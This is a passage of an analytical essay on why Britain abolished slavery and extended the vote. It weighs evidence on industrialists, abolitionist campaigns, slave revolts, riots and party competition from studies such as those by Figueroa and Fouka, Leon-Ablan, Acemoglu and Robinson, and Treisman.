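Industrial parishes also sent more petitions for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities, but no more against abolition. This rules out the possibility that they simply petitioned more about everything.

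The comparison also leaves most of the growth in antislavery feeling unexplained. Petitioning spread across the whole country between 1788 and 1833, and the method subtracts that national rise. It therefore shows that industry caused more petitioning in some places than in others, but not how much smaller the movement would have been without industry.

### Who signed in Manchester

A new cotton mill brought workers and shopkeepers to a parish as well as a mill owner, and any of them could have been behind its petitions. To find out who signed, Figueroa and Fouka examined a petition against the slave trade that Manchester sent to the House of Lords in 1806. It is one of the few petitions that survived the fire that destroyed much of the Palace of Westminster in 1834.

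The petition has 2,348 signatures. Family historians used trade directories to identify the occupations of 281 signatories. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43, followed by 42 textile workers and 23 merchants. Based on an 1813 census, 7.8% of the city's manufacturers signed, compared with 0.5% of its textile workers.

That comparison almost certainly exaggerates the difference. Trade directories mainly listed people with businesses, so many of the 2,000 or so signatories without a known occupation could have been workers.

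The order of the signatures is more informative. People usually signed in a public place, such as an inn or a shop, so the keenest supporters tended to sign first. On average, manufacturers signed on page 3 of the roll, other people with known occupations on page 5, and the rest closer to page 6. Organizers sometimes asked prominent residents to sign early to attract others, so status may explain part of this gap. That would still fit the model, in which industrialists matter because other people follow them.

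Manufacturers were also active from the start. Figueroa and Fouka looked up 3,463 prominent men in the subscription list of the main society against the slave trade in 1787 and found 162 of them. Being a Quaker was the strongest predictor of membership, followed by being a manufacturer or a manufacturer's son. Manufacturers gave the most money.

### How MPs voted in 1833

In 1833 the House of Commons debated the government's plan to abolish slavery. Figueroa and Fouka counted MPs as antislavery if they voted at least once for a shorter apprenticeship or for minimal compensation to slave owners. By that measure, 37.5% of the 546 MPs in the data were antislavery.

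MPs with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely than others to cast an antislavery vote. The gap was still 27 points after controls for party, religion, education, slave ownership and the character of the constituency. There were only 25 such MPs, so the true difference could be from about 10 to 44 points. Slave owners were 21 points less likely than others to vote against slavery.

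| Group of MPs | Share tied to slave ownership | Difference in antislavery voting, after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 30% | −2 points |
| Gentry | 15% | −1 point |
| Nobles | 7% | −10 points |
| Industrialists | 4% (one MP) | +27 points |

Figueroa and Fouka emphasize the nobles, who had far fewer ties to slavery than the merchants but were, if anything, more opposed to abolition. Income from slavery was therefore not the only influence on votes. However, the nobles' 10-point difference falls just short of statistical significance and is weak evidence by itself.

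Other results are clearer evidence against the idea that industrialists opposed slavery for direct profit. Supporters of free trade did not vote significantly differently from others, although they should have been more antislavery if industrialists opposed slavery to end the planters' privileges in the sugar market. Textile manufacturers, who relied on slave-grown cotton, voted much like other industrialists.

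To measure values, the researchers counted words in nearly 7,800 parliamentary speeches. They classed words about harm and fairness as "universalist", meaning concerned with people in general, and words about loyalty and authority as "communal". Industrialists used relatively more universalist words, even in debates unrelated to slavery. MPs who owned slaves were no less universalist than other MPs, which suggests that people did not simply adopt the values that suited their income.

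The speeches are the weakest part of the study. An MP's background explained only about 0.2% of the variation in the index. Among speeches within the same debate, the difference between industrialists and other MPs roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. "Justice" and "injustice" were among the moral words that industrialists used least, relative to other MPs. The voting gap is good evidence that industrialists were more willing to be hard on slave owners, but the speeches do little to establish why.

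MPs' votes also did not track antislavery support in their constituencies. MPs from places that sent many petitions were no more likely to vote against slavery than MPs from places that sent few, and it made no difference whether they had faced an opponent at the last election. But MPs were more likely to vote against slavery if their constituency had more coal or more Quaker meeting houses.

Comparing constituencies cannot rule out an effect of public pressure, because a national campaign can influence every MP at once. At least 130 of the MPs elected in 1832 had promised before the election to support abolition. One was the radical journalist William Cobbett, a fierce critic of the abolitionists, who made the promise while standing in Manchester.

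### Profit or power?

The slave trade was still profitable in 1807, abolition was expensive, and Parliament knowingly kept paying to suppress other countries' slave trade, so a loss of profitability does not explain why Britain abolished slavery. Economic interest does help explain who resisted. Slave owners in Parliament defended slavery, and the government paid them a large sum to get emancipation passed. The only industrialist MP who spoke for the slave trade in 1806 and 1807 was Sir Robert Peel, who had made his fortune in cotton and thought the cotton industry needed the trade.

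The shift in power is a better explanation, particularly for the mass campaigns before 1833. Quakers began the movement for religious reasons, but the shift helped it spread by giving money and influence to people who had little to lose from abolition.

Industry's role in 1807 was smaller. Only four MPs with industrial interests spoke in the debates of 1806 and 1807. Three of them supported the ban, but so did 30 of the 46 other speakers. Even in 1833, 25 industrialists could not have carried a vote by themselves. If industry had a large effect on Parliament, it must have worked mostly through people who were not industrialists, such as landed MPs whose families now earned less from the colonies and more from coal. Figueroa and Fouka's model allows for this, but they did not measure it.

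The northern United States shows that abolition did not require a powerful industrial class. Davis noted in a later essay for The New York Review of Books that eight northern states, from Vermont to New Jersey, abolished slavery or passed laws to end it gradually between 1777 and 1804. They were still mostly farming societies, but their economies depended on slavery much less than the South's did. Slavery ended in the South only after a civil war. In 1860, two-thirds of the richest Americans lived there, and the market value of the country's slaves equaled about 80% of annual national output.

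## What did campaigners and slave revolts add, and would slavery have ended without them?

Industry gave the British campaign richer and more influential supporters, but it does not explain why the campaign began. Before the 1780s many Britons disliked the slave trade, but almost nobody tried to get Parliament to end it. Brown's history of the movement is mainly an attempt to explain how that changed.

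### How disapproval became a campaign

Brown thinks it never took much moral insight to see that slavery was wrong. Roman and medieval lawyers called it contrary to nature, then accepted it as a custom that all nations shared. Europeans often excused slavery by saying it spared captives who would otherwise have died in a just war. By the mid-eighteenth century this excuse had begun to look ridiculous, but slavery went on as before. Brown compares this to eating meat today, which many people think is cruel and do anyway. He thinks it is unusual for people to go from disapproving of something to acting against it.

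Quakers took that step first. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown said this was partly because they had no clergy who could silence dissenters, rejected violence, and were uneasy about wealth. It also helped to live in the northern American colonies, where slaves usually made up 5% or 10% of the population, because a Quaker there could condemn slavery without proposing to overturn the whole society. In Barbados, where the economy depended on slaves, other Quakers soon silenced the dissenters.

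In the 1760s and 1770s American Quakers began to expel members who kept slaves. At first they mostly wanted to restore their own religious discipline. When they asked the wealthy Quakers of London to lobby Parliament against the slave trade, the Londoners refused, because they did not want to attract attention.

The American Revolution made antislavery politically useful. Colonists who objected to British taxes claimed natural rights, and Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker who sent antislavery pamphlets throughout the colonies and England, asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers mocked slaveholders for demanding liberty, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. According to Brown, neither side intended to free anyone. But by blaming each other, they treated slavery as a choice rather than the way of the world, and the shame of defending it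 made opposing it creditable. After Britain lost the war, some of its elite wondered what had gone wrong with the empire and were more willing to listen to people who wanted to reform it.

In 1787, a small group in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Brown considers Thomas Clarkson its most important member, because he was the first to imagine a national public campaign and worked on it until 1807. Clarkson also hoped to make a name for himself. Brown believes that every leading abolitionist except Benezet had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to them as abolition. Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, mentions Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable. Brown does not think such motives made anyone insincere.

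His explanation combines the contest account with something close to the honor account. Dissidents started the campaign, but it spread partly because joining improved people's reputations.

### Petitions, sugar and a long setback

The campaigners' main problem was that few Britons had seen a slave ship or a plantation. Clarkson collected testimony from sailors and ships' surgeons. The society distributed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, and Wedgwood's factory made medallions of a kneeling slave. Former slaves such as Equiano published their own accounts. Families gave up sugar grown by slaves, and in 1792 supporters sent Parliament more than 500 petitions.

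Brown warns against reading too much into the signatures. Most signers owned no slaves and risked nothing, so opposing slavery was an easy way to be virtuous. This helps explain why the cause was much more popular in Britain than in the United States. The sugar boycott is better evidence of commitment, since it at least required people to give up something they enjoyed.

In April 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade, but only gradually. The government minister Henry Dundas had proposed the delay, and *Henry Dundas* (Mullen, 2021) calls him "a great delayer" of abolition. The House of Lords then postponed the matter. As the French Revolution became more violent, and Britain went to war with France in 1793, conservatives came to see any popular campaign as dangerous. The movement lost most of its momentum for a decade.

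It recovered partly through a change of government. After the prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, the new ministry included several politicians who had long favored abolition. They had come to power for other reasons, and abolition was one of the few things they could agree on.

Leon-Ablan (2026), in *Geopolitics and institutional change*, finds that many MPs with ties to the Caribbean economy switched to supporting abolition between December 1806 and February 1807. He attributes this to Britain's conquests in the Caribbean. The new colonies had plenty of undeveloped sugar land and would enjoy the same favorable tariffs as the old ones, but they would develop more slowly without new slaves. He estimates that further slave imports would have pushed sugar prices and planters' profits well below their actual level. The fertile land that Drescher counts as an opportunity for Britain therefore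 threatened its established planters. But these MPs could vote for abolition only because campaigners had spent twenty years getting bills before Parliament.

The ban left more than 700,000 people enslaved in the British West Indies, according to the History of Parliament's *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (2020). Many abolitionists had expected slavery to decline once the trade stopped, but it did not. In 1823 they began asking for better treatment of slaves. Colonial governments mostly ignored these requests, and in 1830 the abolitionists switched to demanding full emancipation. Two years later the Reform Act redistributed seats and widened the vote, bringing in a Parliament much more willing to listen.

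Brown concludes that the campaign's success in 1807 and 1833 depended on political changes that had almost nothing to do with slavery. The campaigners contributed by being ready both times. *Distinguishing Abolition from Reform*, published by the African American Intellectual History Society, argues that it is a mistake to assume policy makers shared the moral convictions of the people who signed petitions.

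### Revolt as a second kind of contest

According to Brown, none of the white campaigners really asked slaves what they wanted. Slaves made their wishes known in other ways. Carrie Gibson writes that captives rebelled on at least 3,500 of an estimated 36,000 slave voyages, according to the Publishers Weekly review of her history, *The Great Resistance*. Slaves in the British colonies also made legal complaints against their owners. *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct* explains that officials had disputed since the late eighteenth century whether slaves were simply private property or royal subjects with a right to legal protection, and that the act of 1833 settled the question.

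The most successful revolt began in August 1791 in Saint-Domingue, then the richest slave colony in the Americas. Slaves burned plantations across the north. The French Revolution had already divided the colony's free population, and Spain and Britain soon invaded. French officials who needed soldiers offered the rebels freedom in 1793, and the government in Paris abolished slavery in all its colonies the next year. Napoleon restored slavery elsewhere and sent an army to regain control of Saint-Domingue in 1802. The former slaves defeated the army and founded Haiti in 1804.

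It is less clear whether revolts helped the campaign in Britain. The historian Michael Craton thought they often hurt it. He noted that until 1823 nobody dared defend rebel slaves in public, and that leading abolitionists decided to lie low after the 1816 rising in Barbados.

Matthews (2002), in *Slave Rebellions in the Discourse of British Anti-Slavery*, thinks Craton missed half of the campaigners' response to slave revolts. They condemned the violence, but they also blamed it on the planters' cruelty and publicized how brutally colonial governments put revolts down. After a revolt in Demerara in 1823, a court sentenced the English missionary John Smith to death for encouraging the rebels. He died in prison, and the House of Commons heatedly debated his case. From then on, abolitionists warned more openly that slavery would lead to further revolts and could cost Britain its colonies.

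The largest revolt in the British Caribbean began in Jamaica on 27 December 1831. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist preacher, had organized it, and the main demand seems to have been payment for work. Rebels lit a fire on a hilltop estate as a signal, and the revolt spread through the northwest of the island. Surviving accounts suggest that Sharpe did not intend it to be so violent. The authorities executed more than 300 people, including him. Parliament abolished slavery less than two years later, but by then Britain had also reformed its electoral system and held an election, so we cannot tell from the timing alone how much the revolt mattered.

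### Did the revolts change votes in Parliament?

*Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan 2024), an unfinished working paper, tries to measure the effect of revolts by comparing places within Britain. Compensation records show where slave owners lived and in which colonies they held slaves. Some English and Welsh towns had many residents who owned slaves in colonies where at least 1,000 people had joined a revolt between 1823 and 1832, while other towns had few. If revolts mattered, MPs from towns with many such owners might have voted differently from other MPs.

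The main abolition bill passed its second reading unopposed, so Leon-Ablan used seven votes from June and July 1833 on compensation and apprenticeship. The abolitionists lost all seven, and lists of who voted on the losing side survive. He counted a constituency as supporting abolition if any of its MPs voted with the abolitionists at least once. By this measure, 89 of the 192 boroughs in his data supported abolition.

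More exposed boroughs were more likely to be among the 89, even after he controlled for county, antislavery petitions, changes in sugar exports, the number of slave owners and whether an MP owned slaves. He estimates that revolts account for 37 to 43 of the 89. That would be a very large effect, but the estimate is imprecise, and given its standard error the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to about 80.

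He also looked at each colony separately. The table gives the estimated increase in the chance of an antislavery vote when a borough had about 2.7 times as many owners with slaves in that colony.

| Colony | Large revolt, 1823–32, as Leon-Ablan classes it | Estimated increase | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | Yes | 15 points | Yes |
| Guyana (Demerara) | Yes | 19 points | Yes |
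| Barbados | No | 5 points | No |
| Antigua | No | 8 points | No |
| St Vincent | No | 17 points | No |

Leon-Ablan takes this as evidence that only revolts moved votes. The St Vincent result makes that less convincing. It is larger than Jamaica's and fails the test only because it is less precise.

A better test uses Jamaica alone, where the rising of 1831–32 affected four parishes in the northwest. Boroughs where more residents owned slaves in those parishes were more likely to vote with the abolitionists, which is hard to explain by differences between colonies. Leon-Ablan got a similar result using the ruggedness of the colonies where a borough's residents owned slaves as an instrumental variable, since mountains made it easier to organize a revolt and escape.

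His explanation is that revolts made slaves less valuable to their owners by destroying buildings, disrupting exports and raising the cost of security. In Jamaica, slave prices dropped after a smaller rising in 1823–24 and kept falling, although his price data end in 1827, before the largest revolt. Slaves also became harder to sell from 1825, when Britain banned almost all sales between colonies. Owners might therefore prefer compensation to keeping their slaves. The Marquess of Chandos, who chaired the planters' lobby, declared himself an abolitionist in early 1833 and later claimed compensation for 379 slaves.

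The votes are a problem for this explanation. One of the amendments that Leon-Ablan counts as abolitionist would have paid apprentices wages, and another would have cut the compensation from £20 million to £15 million. An owner who hoped for a generous payment should have wanted his MP to vote against both. Figueroa and Fouka, who counted similar votes, found that MPs who owned slaves were less likely to side with the abolitionists. Leon-Ablan may well be right that revolts and votes were connected but wrong about why. Perhaps owners' letters and losses persuaded their neighbors that slavery could not last.

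The same data contain evidence that the campaign had an effect. Before the election of 1832–33, abolitionists published lists of candidates who had promised to support them. About 60% of the MPs who had made the promise voted with the abolitionists at least once, compared with 26% of other MPs. After controls, a borough that elected a pledged candidate was 42 percentage points more likely to count as antislavery. Some of these MPs would have voted that way without promising, so the promises cannot explain the whole difference.

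If Leon-Ablan's economic explanation is even partly right, slaves themselves brought about the fall in their value that contributed to abolition in 1833, so contest from below and economic change are not really rival explanations. Williams partly recognized this when he wrote that the alternatives in 1833 were "emancipation from above, or emancipation from below", though he said little about the revolts themselves.

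It would also mean that contest can end an injustice without correcting anyone's moral beliefs. Anderson values resistance for what it teaches the powerful, but an owner who took the compensation because Jamaica had become a bad investment had not necessarily learned anything about justice.

### Marques and his critics

The historian João Pedro Marques, in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*, argues that many scholars now exaggerate the role of revolts. He disputes, for example, Nelly Schmidt's claim that a slave rebellion preceded and hastened every emancipation act in the French, British, Spanish, Danish and Dutch colonies. Marques replies that her claim leaves out most Western countries, and that it is true of the colonies only if we count revolts that happened several decades before emancipation. He also objects to treating every escape, suicide and act of sabotage as part of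 one struggle against slavery. Some supposed conspiracies may never have existed, since the evidence for them came from confessions under torture.

Marques's most general argument, as Darwinian Conservatism's *Slaves Did Not Abolish Slavery* (2017) summarizes it, is that something constant cannot explain a change. Slaves had resisted for thousands of years. Revolts in ancient Rome and the medieval Muslim world were as large and lasted as long as most of those in the Americas, but none of them abolished slavery. Many rebels wanted freedom for themselves and their families, and some former slaves became slave owners. In Marques's view, the idea of abolishing slavery for everyone was new after 1750. He accepts Haiti as the one clear case in which a revolt ended slavery.

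Drescher and Emmer published Marques's essay in *Who Abolished Slavery?*, with replies from other historians. Hilary Beckles answered Marques's subtitle, "An Overinterpretation", with "A Misinterpretation". In earlier work, Beckles had stressed that slaves who fought for their own freedom were allies of the British campaigners. Robin Blackburn, who also replied to Marques, told *International Socialism* that the British movement had guidance from Black abolitionists and needs to be understood alongside the revolutions in America and Haiti.

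Ira Berlin, a historian of American slavery, rejected Marques's position outright and held that Black Americans were mainly responsible for their own emancipation. But he was closer to Marques than he admitted, because he also conceded that most slaves judged rebellion futile and that before the American Revolution it was hard for anyone to imagine a world without slavery.

Marques is right that revolt alone does not explain abolition. But his argument from constancy proves less than he thinks, because the same cause can have a different effect when circumstances change. When slaves rebelled in Jamaica in 1760, Britain had no antislavery movement to publicize the reprisals and no bill that a frightened planter could support. When they rebelled again in 1831, the movement existed, and a bill soon followed. The campaign made the revolts more effective, and the revolts probably strengthened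 the campaign.

### Could slavery have lasted?

Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes that led to abolition were "very unlikely" from the standpoint of the eighteenth century. He mainly meant the start of the movement. Once a lasting movement existed, he thought some kind of law against slavery was much more likely, because each generation would take up the fight again.

His argument rests on how rare such movements were. Slavery existed in most parts of the world for thousands of years. Slaves hated it, and lawyers and theologians knew what was wrong with it. Reformers sometimes challenged particular practices. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas opposed the enslavement of Native Americans in the sixteenth century, and Muslim revivals in West Africa tried to keep Muslims from being sold to Christians. But Brown knows of no earlier movement to abolish slavery for everyone, even though the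 idea of natural rights had existed for centuries.

The philosopher William MacAskill popularized this view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which uses abolition to argue that people can still influence the values of future societies. Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown emphasizes the unusual circumstances after Britain lost its American colonies, while MacAskill emphasizes the choices of individual activists. A movement could depend on rare circumstances without depending on any particular person. Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died as a child, there might still have been a movement, though a different one.

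But something that was rare in the past is not necessarily unlikely under new conditions. Nobody built a railway for thousands of years, and then many countries did within a few decades. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, suggested it would be a strange coincidence if abolition and industry had started in the same country at about the same time for unrelated reasons. Brown agreed that historians have not settled this.

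He was much more dismissive of the idea that people naturally turn against slavery as they become richer and better educated. Rome was rich and held enormous numbers of slaves, and the wealthiest European countries of the eighteenth century were deeply involved in slavery. He also cited the European empires around 1900, which became rich while exploiting their colonies. These examples show that wealth alone does not turn people against slavery. They are weaker evidence against a role for industrial society in particular, because Rome had no factories or mass schooling, and the later empires at least claimed to oppose slavery.

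Brown has a stronger reply to those who think machines and skilled work would eventually have made slavery useless. Slaves worked as officials in Rome, as soldiers and as household servants, and owners kept them for sex and as symbols of status. He knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped paying. Even if slavery had become a poor way to run an economy, many owners would still have wanted it.

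Brown is more cautious in *Making Sense of Moral Change* than he has been elsewhere. He says abolition was not inevitable but declines to call it unlikely or "highly contingent", and he thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. The evidence supports this more cautious view. Slavery was profitable in 1807 and the people who profited from it were powerful, so without a movement it could easily have survived for several more decades. Nobody can know whether it would still be legal somewhere today, because the movement soon affected almost every other country, so there are few unaffected countries to compare.

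### Abolition outside Britain

Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force is too strong. Vermont banned slavery ten years before the London society existed, and the rebels of Saint-Domingue won their freedom while Britain was trying to conquer the colony. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) notes that some countries with less at stake also acted before Britain did. The claim is much closer to the truth for the major slave-trading powers after 1815, because Britain used diplomacy and its navy to make Spain, Portugal and others give up the trade.

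Later abolitions are therefore not independent tests of what would have happened without the British movement. They do show that very different combinations of causes could produce similar laws.

In the United States, slaveholders helped bring about their own defeat by leaving the Union after Abraham Lincoln, who opposed the spread of slavery, won the election of 1860. Lincoln at first fought to restore the Union, not to free the slaves. Hundreds of thousands of slaves then fled to the Union army, forcing its commanders to decide what to do with them, and many of the men enlisted. Marques emphasizes that the four million slaves in the South did not rise up in a general revolt, but flight and military service weakened the South and made slavery harder to restore afterward.

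In *Slavery and Emancipation*, published in Claremont Review of Books, Patrick Rael, a historian of American emancipation, replies to a critic that saying slaves played a part in ending slavery doesn't mean they ended it alone. He thinks the American case was unique in the Atlantic world because slaveholders shared a democratic government with a thriving free-labor economy and held more than their share of power in it. American politicians tried for decades to keep slavery off the agenda. Slavery ended throughout the country only after Union victory and a constitutional amendment.

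Brazil abolished slavery without a civil war, but only in 1888. In 1850 British warships entered its ports to seize slave ships, and Brazil then stopped importing enslaved Africans. An 1871 law promised eventual freedom to children born to enslaved mothers. In the 1880s abolitionists campaigned in the cities and slaves left plantations in large numbers, while many coffee planters began to hire European immigrants. In a study that Leon-Ablan cites, François Seyler and Arthur Silve found that districts with more slavery opposed abolition and those with more immigrants tended to support it. By 1888, foreign force, popular protest, mass escape and immigrant labor had all put pressure on slavery.

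In parts of Africa, abolition came almost entirely from outside. The sultan of Zanzibar, for example, closed his slave markets in 1873 after Britain threatened a naval blockade. These cases fit the elite account but also show its limits, because a foreign government could outlaw slavery without giving the people it freed any power to refuse the labor that replaced it. As Brown told 80,000 Hours, European governments used the fight against slavery to justify colonizing Africa, and then tolerated forms of labor almost indistinguishable from slavery.

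## Was the vote won from below or granted from above?

Before 1832, at most 3% of the English population could vote, but by 1928 nearly every adult in Britain could. Each extension needed the consent of people who already had the vote and would lose influence by sharing it. There is good evidence that pressure from below helped poor men get the vote, though researchers dispute how. For women, competition between parties mattered more, and the threat of revolution hardly mattered.

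### Why elites might give up power

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that European elites extended the vote to poorer men because they feared revolution. Elites would lose less by paying people to go home than by giving up power, but the paper argues that the poor would not trust such an offer, because unrest is temporary and the elite could stop paying once it passed. If the poor could vote, they could keep the payments going themselves.

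Suppose a country has 80 poor people who each earn 50 a year and 20 rich people who each earn 300, so the average income is 100. Taxes cannot go above 40%, because people would switch to work the government cannot tax. The government shares the revenue equally among everyone. In some years the poor can revolt, which would destroy half the economy and give them the other half. People value next year's income at 90% of the same income this year, so 50 a year forever is worth 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 today.

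| Outcome for a poor person | Yearly income | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50 | 500 |
| The elite pays the maximum for one year | 70 once, then 50 | 520 |
| Revolution | 62.5 | 625 |
| Democracy, with the maximum tax every year | 70 | 700 |

A single payment will not prevent a revolution here, because 520 is less than 625. The elite could offer to pay in every year when the poor are able to revolt. If q is the probability of that in any later year, the offer is worth

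700 − 180(1 − q)

because the poor person misses out on 20 in each later year without a threat. If q is 0.25, the offer is worth 565 and the poor revolt. The elite does better to extend the vote, which leaves each rich person with 220 a year instead of nothing. If q is 0.75, the offer is worth 655, so the poor accept it and the elite keeps power.

The model implies that the poor are less likely to get the vote if they can threaten the elite often, because frequent threats make the elite's promise of payments believable even without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced social insurance while Britain and France extended the vote.

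Germany is a doubtful example. Przeworski (2009) points out in *Conquered or Granted?* that Germany introduced broad male suffrage when it unified, and that its social insurance redistributed very little. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that German men could vote, but say the vote meant little because landlords controlled rural voters and parliament could not appoint ministers. Przeworski considers this ad hoc, and he has a point, because their theory is about why elites extend the vote, and Germany's elite did so early.

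### Revolutions in other countries

Przeworski collected data on voting rules around the world since the first representative institutions. He concludes that the poorer classes "fought their way into the representative institutions". Treisman (2020) reports in *Democracy by mistake* that the data cover 348 extensions of the vote, and that these were more frequent after political unrest.

The threat theory predicts this, but unrest could also go with reform for other reasons. For example, people may demonstrate because they can see that the government is about to give way. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, add that Przeworski's test of the theory covers only the years after the First World War, by which time much of Europe had already given most men the vote.

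Aidt and Jensen compared European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events abroad to measure the threat of revolution at home. A revolution in one country may lead rulers elsewhere to conclude that their own position is weaker than they thought, and it may encourage would-be rebels.

One additional revolutionary event was associated with a two-percentage-point increase in the share of men who could vote in neighboring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major suffrage reform. If the chance of reform in a given year was 5%, this would raise it to a little over 8%. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that the link was stronger for countries geographically or linguistically close to the revolution, as one would expect if news of the revolution mattered.

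The comparison controls for national income, urbanization, education, war and inequality, among other things. Aidt and Jensen estimate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the result away. This is the best evidence that revolutionary threats affected when reform came, but it is less informative about rulers' motives. News of a revolution in Paris might frighten a minister in Brussels, but it might also encourage liberals in his own party who had wanted reform for years.

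### Did riots carry the 1832 Reform Act?

Lord Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first major reform of the vote, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Acemoglu and Robinson quote this as evidence that he acted out of fear of revolution. But Grey had to persuade a Parliament full of landowners, so he would have stressed that danger even if he had other reasons. His party, the Whigs, had long wanted limited reform, partly because they expected the new voters to support them.

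Aidt and Franck (2015) used election results to look for the effect of fear of revolution in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*. In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began the Swing riots, protests and machine-breaking that spread across much of the English countryside. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved Grey's reform bill by 302 votes to 301. He called an election to get a larger majority, and the share of English seats held by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9% to 56.6%.

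The researchers mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot within that distance went with a gain of about half a percentage point in the reformers' share of the seats. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away made no clear difference. Nearby riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, so the rioting areas had not simply always favored reform.

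Estimates of the riots' effect vary widely. In the simplest comparison, the riots account for 5.2 points of the reformers' 13.7-point gain. Aidt and Franck call this "about half", but it is 38%. Without those 5.2 points, the reformers would still have won 51.4% of English seats. The claim that the riots gave them their majority therefore depends on other estimates, which are two to five times as large. Some of these use walking time by road from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where the riots began, as an instrumental variable.

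Saiegh (2024) reanalyzes the data in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* and rejects the larger claim. He attributes the gap between the estimates to the assumption that each riot had the same effect, regardless of how many there were or where they happened. He also finds no historical evidence that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs. The riots may have helped the reformers, but the case that they decided the outcome is weak.

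The rioters got nothing from the act. It gave the vote in towns to householders with property worth at least £10 a year, and roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population. Farm laborers still could not vote. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, in which a partial extension has no value as a promise unless it makes the poor a majority of voters. They suggest that adding a middle class to the model could explain why reform came in several steps.

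If the threat came from the middle class, the protests of May 1832 are more relevant than the Swing riots. The House of Lords had blocked the bill and Grey had offered his resignation. Unrest spread through the industrial towns, with some support from middle-class organizations such as the Birmingham Political Union. The king then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and its opponents stopped blocking it.

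Peaceful pressure also seems to have influenced Parliament. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform, along with political expedience, played an important role in the vote that the reformers won by one. In an early draft of their paper on the riots, they reported that MPs responded to demonstrations, meetings and petitions, but not directly to riots near their constituencies.

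In *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021) give pressure from below a much smaller role. They argue that the Whigs wanted to limit the power of the Crown and its ministers. Once Parliament was more independent, it could safely pay for professional police, and it soon did. On this view, the reform was part of an elite plan to make the state better at controlling unrest, though the unrest still gave the elite a reason to want better police.

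The next reform, in 1867, fits the threat model better in its timing and scope. It followed riots in London's Hyde Park and made working-class men a majority of voters in every urban constituency. But share prices reacted badly to the bill, according to a study of the London stock market by Turner and Zhan, which Aidt and Franck cite. This suggests that investors didn't think the bill was saving them from a revolution.

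### Rulers who made mistakes

Treisman asks whether rulers meant to share power at all. He wrote histories of 270 democratizations between 1800 and 2015 and compared them with five theories of why rulers might deliberately choose democracy: to prevent revolution, to get citizens to fight in a war, to beat a rival party, to reduce corruption or to end a long deadlock. Between 22% and 39% of the cases probably fit at least one of these theories, depending on how democratization is defined. About 5% fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, and Treisman considers only South Africa in 1994 a very probable example of it.

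In 67% to 85% of cases, rulers made at least one mistake that probably helped bring about democracy. For example, King Louis-Philippe of France refused to give the vote to even fifty thousand more people in 1848, and a revolution overthrew him. In 1988 General Augusto Pinochet held a referendum on his rule in Chile because he was certain he would win. When he lost, he wanted emergency powers, but the other members of his junta refused to grant them.

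Some of these judgments depend on hindsight. Treisman counts a decision as a mistake if another available choice would have given the regime a better chance of survival, and that is easier to see after the regime has fallen. A research assistant who independently classified 14 of the cases mostly agreed with him, but used the same sources. Treisman also studied only successful democratizations, so he cannot tell whether rulers who kept power made fewer mistakes. He says he makes no general causal claims.

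His findings count against the idea of a careful bargain much more than against the contest account. Historians mention popular mobilization in 75% to 84% of his cases. Louis-Philippe's stubbornness led to his overthrow because people in Paris were ready to act against him. If nobody had organized against him, it might have kept him in power.

This also helps reconcile Treisman with Aidt and Jensen. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, protesters want redistribution, the ruler gives them the vote to guarantee it, and they go home. Often the protesters wanted something else, or overthrew the ruler and changed the constitution themselves. Unrest can therefore make democracy more likely without working the way the theory describes. Many of these changes also look contingent, since a more skillful ruler might have held on for years.

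### Why parties gave women the vote

Treisman leaves women's suffrage out because he thinks it probably had different causes. Acemoglu and Robinson agree. British suffragettes destroyed letter boxes, cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but never came close to overthrowing the government. Acemoglu and Robinson think British women got the vote mostly because society's attitude to women had changed. They reason that votes for women would not move much money from rich to poor, so elites had less reason to resist.

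Przeworski finds that electoral calculation, not the threat of revolution, best explains when women got the vote. He argues that once working-class men could vote, parties competed to represent them and treated women's suffrage as "an instrument of electoral competition".

In *Women & the Vote* (2020), the political scientist Dawn Teele explains how this calculation could lead to reform. She first distinguishes four routes by which countries enfranchised women.

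| Route | Share of countries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 44% | Some or all men could vote first, and women later |
| Imposed | 28% | A conqueror or colonial power decided |
| Universal | 15% | Men and women got the vote together |
| Hybrid | 14% | Some men had voted earlier, and a new constitution after a change of regime included everyone |

Her explanation covers the gradual route, where women had to persuade politicians whom men had elected. In a two-party race, a party that expects 49% of men's votes will lose if only men vote. If as many women as men vote, and 53% of the women choose that party, its total rises to 51% and it wins, so it has a good reason to support women's suffrage. A party that expects 60% of men's votes will win anyway and has nothing to gain from the risk of adding new voters.

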